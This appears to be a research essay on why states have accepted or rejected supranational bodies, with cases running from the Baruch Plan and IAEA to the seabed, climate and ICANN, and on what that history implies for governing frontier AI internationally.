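# What the history of supranational institution proposals implies for international AI bodies

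## What counts as a supranational body and as its adoption

Since 1945 governments have considered many proposals to give an international body authority over a technology or a shared resource. The first, in 1946, covered atomic energy. Later proposals covered deep-seabed minerals, then the ozone layer and the climate, then internet domain names and addresses. Governments adopted some of these proposals, weakened others before adopting them, and rejected the rest. Researchers, companies and governments now make similar proposals for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the time. Some of the proposed bodies would only report on these models, while others would inspect laboratories or license training. The older proposals are the closest available thing to evidence about which of these bodies states would accept.

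That evidence is easy to misread because the usual terms are loose. "International institution" covers an agency whose inspectors enter nuclear plants and a panel of scientists who write reports. "Adopted" can mean that diplomats have agreed on a text or that an organisation is operating under it, so two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether a treaty counts as a success.

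### Supranational and intergovernmental bodies

A supranational body is an international body that can bind its member states, or act inside them, without needing every member's consent to each decision. In an intergovernmental body, the members keep control of each decision, usually because decisions need consensus or any member may opt out. Hooghe (2017), in *International Authority*, traces the contrast to two founders of the field. Inis Claude considered an organisation supranational when it had achieved "substantial emancipation from the control of national governments". Ernst Haas described the intergovernmental pattern as national delegates acting on instructions and deciding mostly by unanimity, with help from a weak secretariat.

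A body can be supranational even if its members have the right to leave. A member of the European Union may withdraw, as the United Kingdom did, but while it remains a member, EU law binds it even when it voted against that law. Hooghe therefore distinguishes authority from sovereignty, and holds that an organisation can have authority over a state that retains the legal right to leave.

States can give up the final say over decisions in two ways. Delegation means giving tasks and powers to an international staff, court or agency. Pooling means deciding jointly by a vote that can go against some of the participating states. A government that delegates risks the staff pursuing their own agenda, while one that pools may be outvoted. In *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, the political scientists Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue that the causes differ too. They say states delegate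 to reduce the work of constant negotiation, which grows with an organisation's size and breadth, whereas pooling depends on whether governments will surrender the national veto.

Pooling and delegation are only weakly related in practice. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017), in *From Scoring to Aggregation*, scored 76 international organisations on both for each year from 1950 to 2010 and found a correlation of 0.14. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which writes safety and pollution rules for shipping, pools a great deal and delegates little. Its member states vote by simple majority, and its staff of about 300 mostly provides secretarial support. The West African community ECOWAS delegates a great deal and pools little. Its secretariat has the sole right to propose policy in almost every area and its court hears cases from private individuals, but governments have kept their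 veto in nearly every area. The South Asian association SAARC does hardly any of either. The two best-known examples, the European Union and the World Trade Organization (WTO), score high on both and are therefore a poor guide to the rest.

The scoring method shows where authority can be lost. Scores run from 0 (purely intergovernmental) to 1 (purely supranational) across six areas of decision: admitting members, suspending them, changing the constitution, setting the budget, dealing with members who do not pay, and making policy. For delegation, the coders ask how independent of governments each organ is, what role it has in setting the agenda and making the final decision, and how strong the organisation's court is. For pooling, they start from the voting rule. A decision that each state takes alone scores 0, consensus scores 0.33, a supermajority 0.66 and a simple majority 1. They then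 multiply this score by a weight for what happens after the vote: 1 if the decision binds everyone, 0.75 if it binds only conditionally, and 0.25 if it is not binding. They reduce the score further if states must ratify the decision.

An assembly that passes recommendations by simple majority scores 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 for its final decisions, less than the 0.33 for an assembly that needs consensus but whose decisions bind at once. So a majority-voting clause in a draft charter is weak evidence that the body would be supranational.

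Most organisations remain near the intergovernmental end. Among the 51 that existed throughout 1975 to 2010, Hooghe and colleagues found that average delegation rose from 0.16 to 0.24 and average pooling from 0.29 to 0.35. Governments are especially reluctant to let an international staff take the final decision. The coders found two secretariats with that power. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community had it over its budget and some policy between 1952 and 1967, and the Commonwealth's secretariat has had this power since 2004 in cases where members fall behind with their payments.

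These measures cover only written rules. Hooghe compares them to a study of speed limits that leaves out how many people speed. Practice can differ greatly from the rules. Under the Luxembourg Compromise of 1966, an unwritten understanding, a member of the European Community could veto a decision by invoking a vital national interest, regardless of the voting rules. Practice moved partway back toward the written rules in 1982, when the other members refused to let Margaret Thatcher use this veto to block a deal on farm prices.

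### Six levels of authority

Delegation and pooling describe who decides. A separate six-step scale of what the body may do is enough to compare most proposals.

| Level | What the body may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inform | Gather and share knowledge | Interpol, which combines what police forces know about drugs and human trafficking |
| 2. Convene | Bring governments together to bargain | The annual G7 summit |
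| 3. Set standards | Write common rules for states to apply | The IMO's rules on ship safety |
| 4. Inspect | Check on the spot whether members keep their commitments | The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons |
| 5. License or penalise | Permit an activity, or punish a breach | The WTO, which can authorise trade retaliation |
| 6. Own or operate | Hold property or run facilities | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory |

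Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, draw finer distinctions, identifying eight types of authority that states may grant, including the power to make law, judge disputes, control an agenda and pass powers on to others. They also note that a G7 summit involves at most a minimal grant of authority, since the leaders hand nothing to the group in advance. In that sense, Level 2 involves very little delegation.

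Levels 4 and 5 each cover a wide range. Verification, meaning outside checks on whether a state or company keeps its commitments, can be anything from voluntary reports to compulsory visits, and only the compulsory end belongs at level 4. At level 5, the WTO only allows the injured state to retaliate, while the International Criminal Court can imprison individuals. Powers at both levels are unusual. A second dataset, *The International Authority Database*, finds monitoring and enforcement relatively weak across international organisations, which have most authority in setting agendas and settling disputes.

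A higher level does not always mean that a body is more supranational or demands more of its members. CERN is at level 6, the top of the scale, but it asks its members mainly for money, because it runs its own machines and leaves national laboratories alone. An agency that owned every laboratory of a given kind would also be at level 6, but states would see joining it as a very different commitment.

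### What a state gives up by joining

The sovereignty cost of a body is what a state gives up by joining it: freedom of action, secrecy, property, or the final say on a decision. What the state gives up depends on the body's level. Standards require it to give up freedom of action. Inspection requires it to give up secrecy as well, and international ownership requires it to give up property.

Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal rank these costs by severity in an article on hard and soft law that Bradley and Kelley quote. In the mildest case, a state gets a different outcome on a particular issue from the one it wanted. In a more serious case, it loses authority over a whole area of policy, as the euro countries did when the European Central Bank took over their interest rates. The most serious cases are encroachments on the state itself, on its territory or its relations with its own citizens.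 Foreign command of national troops would be an example.

Governments can make an agreement less burdensome by accepting softer law. Hard law sets precise, legally binding obligations and has a third party, such as a court, interpret them. Soft law relaxes at least one of those features: the wording is vaguer, the duty is weaker, or no third party rules on breaches. Soft law is easier to agree on and leaves room to adjust when nobody yet knows how a problem will develop, but it also makes it easier for a state to evade its commitments.

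Bradley and Kelley have a reservation about the term "sovereignty cost". Making binding agreements is one of the things sovereign states do, and an international body may give a government more control over goods, diseases or pollution that cross its borders. The reservation is fair, so a high sovereignty cost is not by itself a reason to stay out, because a state may gladly accept it if the benefits are large enough.

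How much a state gives up also depends on the subject and on the state's own situation. It gives up the most when the subject is security, because its survival is at stake, and it also gives up a lot on matters that governments have always regulated at home, such as criminal law. It gives up less on the high seas or outer space, where no state had full control to begin with. Bradley and Kelley show how states differ by comparing the Dominican Republic with Iran. Both accept the same restrictions on nuclear weapons on paper, but the Dominican Republic has neither the means nor the wish to build any, so only Iran gives up much in practice.

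That comparison suggests that the states that would give up the most to such a body are often the ones it needs. A pivotal state is one whose absence would defeat the body's purpose. Great-power consent is narrower and means acceptance by the strongest states in the field the body is meant to govern. The two groups overlap but are not identical. Liberia and Panama, for example, are not great powers, but so many of the world's ships fly their flags that a shipping treaty would achieve little without them.

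### Four stages of adoption

A proposal passes through up to four stages on its way to adoption, and it can fail at any of them. Negotiators agree on a text, the text enters into force, the pivotal states join, and the body works with the powers its designers planned.

Ratification is the formal consent that each state gives at home after an agreement is reached and before it enters into force. Hooghe distinguishes four rules. A decision may need ratification by every member, bind only the members that ratify it, bind all members once a certain number have ratified, or need no ratification at all. IMO conventions, for example, needed ratification by two-thirds of the members, which became harder to obtain as membership spread beyond the original shipping nations. In 1972 the organisation began to presume consent unless a state objected within a set time. Rules now take effect sooner, but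 a government that objects in time can still stay outside them, so the IMO is less supranational than its majority votes suggest.

Most treaties enter into force once a set number of states have ratified them, regardless of how powerful those states are. A treaty can therefore become law without the most powerful states. The treaty that created the International Criminal Court needed sixty ratifications and entered into force in July 2002, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined. If adoption means entry into force, the court was adopted without the consent of these great powers, but if adoption requires them to join, it has so far failed. Whether the case shows that adoption needs great-power consent therefore depends on which stage is treated as adoption.

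Membership does not guarantee a working body either. The Security Council can enforce judgments of the International Court of Justice, but Bradley and Kelley reported in 2008 that it had never done so. Members can also withhold the funds an organisation needs to operate. The Arab Maghreb Union has a secretariat and regular meetings of ministers, but its council of presidents has not met since 1994. States can also reverse their commitments, as the United States did in 2005 when it withdrew from the protocol that let the International Court of Justice settle disputes over consular rights.

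A crisis trigger is a sudden event that leads governments to accept a body or power they had refused or ignored. For example, after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967 and spilled its oil, governments gave the IMO, which had until then dealt with safety at sea, the added task of setting environmental standards.

### Twelve proposals in four fields

Atomic energy, the seabed, climate and ozone, and the internet suit a comparison because each of them saw several designs for much the same task, some far more ambitious than others. The problem stays roughly constant while the authority on offer changes. The twelve proposals are these:

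- **Atomic energy:** the Atomic Development Authority that the United States proposed in 1946; the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); and Euratom, the European atomic energy community.
- **The seabed:** the international authority for deep-sea mining in the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the 1994 agreement that revised it.
- **Climate and ozone:** the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC); the new authority for the atmosphere that the 1989 Hague Declaration called for; the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer; and the compliance system of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.
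- **The internet:** the 2005 plans for United Nations control of internet naming; the 2012 telecommunication treaty; and the 2016 handover in which the United States gave up its supervision of ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates internet names and addresses.

Not all of these would pass a strict test for an international organisation. Hooghe excludes the IPCC as a temporary commission, and ICANN is a private corporation. Bradley and Kelley use a broader category, "international body", which can include temporary commissions and private bodies to which states have granted some authority. They give the example of the privately funded board whose accounting standards the European Union made compulsory. The broader category is more useful for AI because several of the candidates are networks, panels or private bodies.

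Twelve cases are too few for statistics, and they are not independent of one another. For example, the 1982 seabed convention had to exist before it could be revised in 1994. The sample also leans towards conflict, because all four fields attracted ambitious proposals and open disputes over sovereignty, whereas some technical organisations pool authority with little public notice. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for instance, has no national veto in any of the six areas that Hooghe and colleagues score. A sample of similar bodies would make states look much more willing to be outvoted.

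## Four views of what decides adoption

Political scientists have argued for decades about why states accept some international bodies and refuse others, and researchers in AI governance have taken up the argument. Some credit the great powers (the power view), some the design of the body (the design view), and some the crisis that came before it (the crisis view). Others doubt that anyone can learn much about AI from the older cases (the sceptical view). Few writers hold any of these views in a pure form.

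### The power view

The power view comes from realism, a school of international relations that explains what states do by power and national interest. *The False Promise of International Institutions* (Mearsheimer 1994) builds on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, every state has some means of attacking others, no state can be certain what another intends now or later, states want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to do so. Under these assumptions, a government has to consider how an agreement will change its position relative to its rivals, as well as what it will gain. The stronger of two rivals therefore has a reason to refuse a treaty that would make both safer if it would also let the weaker one catch up.

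Mearsheimer accepts that states often cooperate, but he holds that institutions rest on the self-interested calculations of the great powers and have no independent effect on how states behave, so they "matter only on the margins". His argument is about whether institutions keep the peace, but it extends easily to why they exist. If the great powers' calculations determine what a body is, then it will exist where they want one and have the powers they want it to have.

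Stephen Krasner, who also stressed national power, made a more precise argument from the history of global communications. No common rules emerged for cross-border radio broadcasting or for observing other countries by satellite, where power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles. Governments did agree on rules for sharing the radio spectrum, because two transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other and even a strong state could not secure a clear channel alone. Those rules later changed as national power changed. A strong state therefore has most reason to want an international body when it cannot get the result it wants by itself, and much less reason when it leads in a technology and expects to manage the dangers at home.

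Weaker states also join bodies that seem to serve the strong. Lloyd Gruber tries to explain why in *Ruling the World*, a book on supranational institutions. He argues that if a few strong states can go ahead without the rest, the others can no longer keep the status quo and must choose between joining and staying outside. They may join a body that they would have preferred never to exist. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insight into why states join against the logic of the balance of power, but disagrees with his account of why institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. If Gruber is right, a large membership is weak evidence that the members liked the design.

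The power view therefore implies that a proposal will fail whenever one of the strongest states in the field opposes it, however well drafted it is. It also implies that bodies will change when the balance of power changes.

Governments put a lot of effort into institutions, which is hard to explain if institutions hardly matter. Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, cited this effort and found it hard to believe that policymakers, who mostly think in realist terms, share a collective delusion. A realist can reply that great powers support institutions because they are useful instruments. This reply is consistent with the view that power decides adoption, but it means giving up Mearsheimer's stronger claim that institutions hardly matter, since a useful instrument must have some effect.

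*The False Premise of Realism* (Ruggie 1995) raises a different problem, using the origin of the United Nations. Franklin Roosevelt first had in mind a regional security order under "four policemen", but he came to think that only a worldwide scheme would appeal to the American public. The strongest state of the day did want a body, as the power view requires, but its voters had considerable influence on which body it wanted. An observer could not have predicted that influence from the distribution of power between states.

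*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue along these lines about AI governance. They contrast the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve US dominance, with the later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). In their account, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. They consider a comparable bargain on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what stability in AI would mean.

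In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the legal scholar Chesterman (2025) finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Governments outside the European Union have hesitated to pass new laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. A United Nations advisory body found that the G7 countries were party to all of the prominent international AI efforts it examined, while more than a hundred states were party to none. But Chesterman thinks the most important divide may be between governments and companies. By 2022, industry was releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked. Realists focus on states, but if firms hold much of the leverage, a body could have every great power's consent and still struggle to govern the technology.

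### The design view

Robert Keohane is the best-known defender of international institutions. Mearsheimer himself notes that liberal institutionalism, the theory associated with Keohane, is about how rules can help self-interested states cooperate. Two governments may both stand to gain from a deal and still fail to reach it, because each expects the other to cheat and neither can check. A body that collects information and exposes cheating can change their decision without changing their goals.

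Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal developed this in 2001 into what they called rational design. They treated a body's membership, the issues it covers, how members control it and how easily they can adjust its rules as deliberate answers to particular problems. For example, states that are unsure how a problem will develop should want flexible terms. On this account, a proposal may have been rejected because it fitted its problem badly, and a better version could still pass.

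The design view implies that the same states, facing the same problem, will refuse a body that requires them to give up a lot and accept one that requires less, especially if it shares out some benefit. It also implies that a weak body can grow, because members who have seen it work may trust it with more responsibility. The International Maritime Organization's move into pollution rules is an example, but it followed the *Torrey Canyon* spill, so the crisis view could also explain it.

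*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest application to AI. It compares five security arrangements for technologies with both civilian and military uses: the IAEA, the START treaties on American and Russian strategic weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods, and the Biological Weapons Convention. Several features it describes make membership easier to accept for the states whose membership matters most. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board, 13 go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the members elect the other 22 for two years. The agency's inspectors report to that board, which can refer a case to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. The IAEA and the OPCW both help their members with peaceful uses, so states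 gain something by joining. Terms can also loosen over time. Under the first START treaty, inspectors continuously monitored certain facilities, while its successor New START relies on periodic visits and data exchanges, perhaps because continuous monitoring is expensive and trust had improved.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal process for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons under it until defectors exposed the programme. The United States later rejected a proposed verification method because it might reveal proprietary information. The convention's entry into force supports the design view, since states accepted an agreement that required them to reveal little, but it failed at the last stage of adoption, where a body has to work. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and that states will probably allow only as much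 transparency as they think the danger warrants. These conclusions conflict because the inspections that make an agreement worth having are the part that states are most reluctant to accept.

A more basic weakness is that all five of their cases are arrangements that states concluded. Without rejected proposals for comparison, nobody can tell whether reserved seats and shared benefits won governments over, or whether governments that already wanted an agreement wrote such clauses into it. New START also had a workable design, but its inspection rules could not keep Russia participating. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine.

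Campaigners for AI agreements tend to draw a lesson about design from the failure of 1946. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, treats the failure as a sign of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, and recommends that AI frameworks include measures to make giving it up easier. A blog post, *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, offer a scheme they call "NPT+", in which a limited number of states would have advanced AI, accept norms for its use and share its benefits. One attraction is that it might need less invasive monitoring. But its backers would have to persuade the excluded states to accept it, and critics have long accused the nuclear regime of dividing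 the world into ranks.

### The crisis view

John Kingdon, who studied how issues reach the agenda of the United States government, described three streams that mostly develop independently: problems that people notice, solutions that specialists have prepared, and the political mood. Occasionally, often after a shock, the three come together and a "policy window" opens. It soon closes, which favors people who already have a plan. G. John Ikenberry made a related argument about the ends of major wars, when the old order has collapsed and the victors have unusual freedom to build a new one. Post-war settlements are mixed evidence, though, because a war that makes room for new institutions also determines which states are strongest.

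If the crisis view is right, new bodies should cluster after shocks and resemble plans drafted beforehand. Proposals that come too long after a shock should fail, even if they would have passed a year earlier.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the attempts to bring atomic energy under international control between 1944 and 1951, the case that seems to suit this view best. It identifies two conditions under which governments take normally extreme proposals seriously. The new technology must be spectacularly disruptive, which widens the range of politically feasible policies, and there must be a sense of rupture in international affairs. Both conditions held in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, drawn up that spring for the State Department, proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous nuclear plant.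 The United Nations Charter, signed the year before, imposed nothing so intrusive, and no other weapon attracted proposals of this kind in the 1940s.

They give four reasons the report gained support. Officials and the public believed that the next major war would wipe out cities. A terrible war had just made people feel that ordinary politics had failed. Reconstruction and American influence were already producing new organisations. The atomic scientists, suddenly famous, campaigned for control.

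The resulting support was broad but shallow. Zaidi and Dafoe pay particular attention to the realists among the supporters, a minority who often held powerful posts. Some hoped to please the public and to blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. Secretary of State James Byrnes set up the committee that produced the report partly to keep atomic policy in his own department. Others may have backed the official American proposal because they thought it conceded as much as the United States safely could, and they preferred no deal to conceding more.

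Such supporters changed their minds easily. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, advised in December 1944 against giving the Soviet Union atomic information without a real concession in return. In July 1945 he wanted to make Soviet liberalisation a precondition for cooperation. By September he had dropped that demand and was urging a direct agreement with Moscow. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that his approaching retirement helped, since he could leave a legacy at little personal risk. They suggest that advocates of ambitious schemes look for officials who are about to leave office. President Truman lost interest by the middle of 1946 as relations with the Soviet Union worsened. A year later even J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the experts who wrote the report, was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

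Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Some obstacles were structural. Any transfer of control had to proceed in stages, and each stage favoured one side. The American proposal began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end and could walk away before then. Monitoring raised a similar problem, because inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown an attacker where to strike.

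The two governments' interests also worked against international control. Many American officials valued the bomb as a deterrent and a diplomatic lever, and they expected to keep the monopoly for years. Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually predicted that it would last twenty years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Stalin had committed himself fully to a Soviet bomb after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. Clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have changed the result. Zaidi and Dafoe think a different result would have required a very different history, such as one in which the Soviet Union was content to be the junior power or the two countries had rough military parity.

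This is a problem for the crisis view. The shock of the bomb made a radical plan official American policy and brought it before a United Nations commission, where the interests of the two strongest states stopped it. The crisis explains why the plan was proposed but not why it failed, which the power view does explain. The shock also worked against international control, because the same explosions that frightened people into supporting it showed every government how valuable the weapon was.

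The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several of the people involved believed they could not prevent it, and governments took more than a decade after the war to create the first international nuclear authority, the IAEA. That delay is hard to explain if the agency came from a brief opportunity opened by the shock of 1945. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted to share civilian technology and limit the spread of weapons, but he also wanted to draw attention away from military uses of nuclear energy and to shape the emerging world order.

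### The sceptical view

Sceptics doubt that these historical arguments settle anything about AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the usual objections to the comparison. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Companies do most AI research, experts disagree about the risks, and AI develops quickly and unpredictably. Many of the reviewed authors therefore reject copying the IAEA directly, even when they borrow parts of it.

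Zaidi and Dafoe treat the episode as a single observation, and think one large shock to the decision-makers might have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to put more weight on how people behaved than on how the episode ended. They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but they see no comparable plateau for AI, which would make restraint harder. The world also saw what the bomb did to two cities, whereas AI may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control it. However, they judged in 2021 that the great powers knew more about one another than in 1946 and that their interests were less directly opposed, which would make agreement easier.

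Röhrlich argues that most proliferation crises centered on disagreements about where the line lay between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology. This is her reply to critics of the analogy with AI, who often say that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI has none. Governments drew the line through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted whatever they could agree on, even where more foolproof instruments were available. She concludes that nuclear history offers lessons but no blueprints.

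Hatz takes the objections seriously but defends the nuclear analogy. She argues that researchers use it for purposes that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history gives them concepts such as deterrence, examples of radical proposals that serious people once considered, and warnings about what will not work. Her defence holds for the concepts and examples, but the warnings need more care. Some authors infer from the failure of 1946 that rivals will reject any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. That inference assumes the same fear of permanent inferiority in both cases, so it depends on similarity as much as the proposal to copy the IAEA does.

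The sceptical view does not predict which AI body will succeed, but one of its consequences can be tested against the historical record. If the nature of a technology decides what kind of governance is possible, a rule that fits atomic energy should fail for the seabed, the climate and the internet. These fields differ from atomic energy, and from one another, in who holds the technology, how visible the danger is and how easily outsiders can check on it. A condition that holds in all four fields would be much harder to dismiss as peculiar to atomic energy.

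### Three questions that divide the views

**Did great-power consent matter more than sovereignty cost?** The two are hard to separate because a great power usually consents to bodies that take little sovereignty from it. The power view gains support if a great power refused a body that would have taken almost none, or left one for reasons unrelated to its terms. The design view gains support if governments rejected a proposal and then accepted a version that required them to give up less sovereignty, while the balance of power and the stakes stayed much the same. That support is stronger if the holdouts had named in advance the clauses they wanted changed. The revision of the seabed convention comes closest to this second case. Even there, it matters who wrote the new terms, because a realist would also expect a redesign that merely gives the strongest state what it demanded.

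A list of institutions that followed disasters cannot show whether crises cause adoption, because people remember the disasters that produced institutions. The list also has to include shocks that produced no body and bodies that appeared without a shock. For each case, it should record whether the plan existed before the event, which governments changed position afterwards, and whether their support lasted until ratification. The experience of 1946 suggests scoring each stage of adoption separately, because a crisis may get a proposal onto the agenda without helping it through the later stages. The best evidence for the crisis view would be a pivotal state that refused a specific body and then accepted it soon after a shock, although neither its relative power nor what it stood to lose by joining had changed.

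**Is AI comparable with the older cases?** Each lesson from those cases depends on particular features of a technology, so counting similarities will not settle the question. Lessons about inspection, for example, depend on whether there is something physical to inspect. Baker, whose work Hatz reviews, thinks verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was at its most successful, if inspectors concentrate on advanced chips and governments develop the methods in time. Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on computing hardware, point out that chips emit no radiation that would reveal them and that a trained model, once released, can spread without the chips. Trials of chip monitoring would test that disagreement more directly than further study of the 1940s. Lessons about consent depend on whether a government that signs an agreement can make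 its own companies comply, and national regulators' dealings with AI firms are already producing evidence on that.

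## Atomic energy from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA and Euratom

Between 1946 and 1958, governments considered three international bodies for atomic energy. They failed to agree on the Atomic Development Authority, which would have controlled the world's uranium and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. They did agree to create the IAEA, which owned almost nothing. Six West European countries also created Euratom, which had extensive ownership rights on paper.

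### Why inspection looked hopeless in 1946

In January 1946 Secretary of State Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, what safeguards the United States would need if atomic energy came under international control. The committee passed the work to five consultants: Oppenheimer, three company executives and, as chairman, David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), came out in March and is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The consultants started from the idea most people had at the time, a treaty outlawing the bomb with inspectors to enforce it, but ended up unanimously rejecting it.

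Atomic energy was hard to control because making fuel for power and making material for bombs involve mostly the same steps. A government that had promised to use its plants peacefully could change its mind late in the process, and until then outsiders would have only its word. No single checkpoint would be reliable enough to catch a violation, so an international agency would have to monitor every step on every route from the mine to the weapon. Its staff would also have to know as much as the people running the plants, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

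Barnard and colleagues thought the human difficulties were worse. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors to check accounts and instruments, question staff of every rank, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. They expected that good scientists would not want the job. Local people would resent privileged foreigners going through their mines and factories, and Americans would probably resent it as much as anyone. Every visit would also imply that the host was lying. Rivals already suspected each other, and a country that feared its neighbour had a secret programme would have a reason to start its own.

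### What the authority would own

The consultants proposed changing what counted as a violation. When states may mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine learns little until someone shows where the ore is going. Under the proposal, only an international authority could mine uranium or operate reactors that make plutonium, so any other such mine or reactor would be a violation from the day it opened. Its discovery alone would be a "red light", and inspectors would no longer have to establish anyone's intentions.

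An activity counted as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of bomb-making: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of the right quality, or building the weapon. The Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on these activities:

- prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium;
- enriching uranium;
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it;
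- research on atomic explosives, so that nobody could know more about bombs than the authority did.

States and companies would keep the rest under licence, including most research, radioactive tracers for medicine, small reactors and some power stations. The power stations would lease "denatured" fuel from the authority, which had been mixed with a substance that made it unsuitable for explosives. Barnard and colleagues estimated that the authority would produce about half of all atomic power, as a by-product of making the fuel, if atomic power grew large.

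This was a level 6 body, but its designers expected it to need far less inspection than a level 4 body. They foresaw no large-scale inspections except of raw materials. If the authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it would take its evidence to a body such as the International Court of Justice, which might then ask the government to open the site. The consultants thought this procedure would affect sovereignty little enough to be practical. They said less about how the authority's ownership itself would affect sovereignty. They left for later the questions of how to compensate a country for its mines and how to sell electricity from an international plant inside a national economy, which they considered hard but soluble.

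The plan considered what would happen if a country seized the international authority's property. The authority could not defend a plant against the country it stood in, and any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. So the plan called for spreading plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance". A seizure would be a public act of aggression that no government could pass off as research, and other countries could take over the similar plants on their own soil and respond. In 1946 all the big plants were in the United States, and other nations had only American good intentions for security.

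The arrangement offered warning rather than prevention, and the warning might be short. When the American delegate presented the plan in June, he said a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Spreading the plants across countries would therefore have removed the American advantage by bringing every host country closer to a bomb. He also said the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure, although the consultants had relied on it to distinguish safe activities from dangerous ones.

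### Baruch's penalties and Gromyko's ban

That delegate was Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised two earlier presidents. He spoke on 14 June 1946 to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of Canada and the eleven members of the Security Council. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' scheme, but he referred to "managerial control or ownership" where they had mostly referred to ownership.

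Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. He listed five offences, including possessing an atomic bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and wilfully interfering with the authority's work. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as governments could make them. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could punish a state only if none of its five permanent members objected, so each of them could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations only. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the controls and penalties were in operation.

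Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a much simpler draft treaty. According to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), signatories would promise not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy all their stocks within three months. A committee would study policing and sanctions. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in support of the American plan.

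The American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to abolish national atomic bombs, but they disagreed about who should take the first risk. Under the American plan, other countries would accept international controls first, and the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs in return for signed promises, before anyone could check whether those promises were being kept. If the process stopped halfway, the country that had gone first would have lost something it could not easily recover.

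The consultants had foreseen this problem but left it to the negotiators, reasoning that the sequence might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect how well it worked afterwards. They also reassured their government that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would be in a favourable position because the plants would still be on its soil. Acheson's committee added in its covering letter that the plan did not require the country to stop making bombs at the outset or on any particular date. These assurances made the plan easier to support in Washington, but the State Department published them, so Soviet officials could read them too.

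### The vote and the end of the commission

The Soviet position changed during the autumn, at least in its wording. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In October a physicist advising the Soviet delegation warned that the Soviet case looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov proposed adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. However, these bodies would be part of the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

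Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946. Ten countries voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote sent a report to the Security Council, where a Soviet veto was certain to stop the plan. The first Soviet reactor had started up less than a week before the vote, although the other delegations learned of it only years later. The French chemist Goldschmidt, who took part in the talks, concluded in *When the IAEA was born* that Moscow had decided to rely on its technicians and "not to negotiate from a position of weakness".

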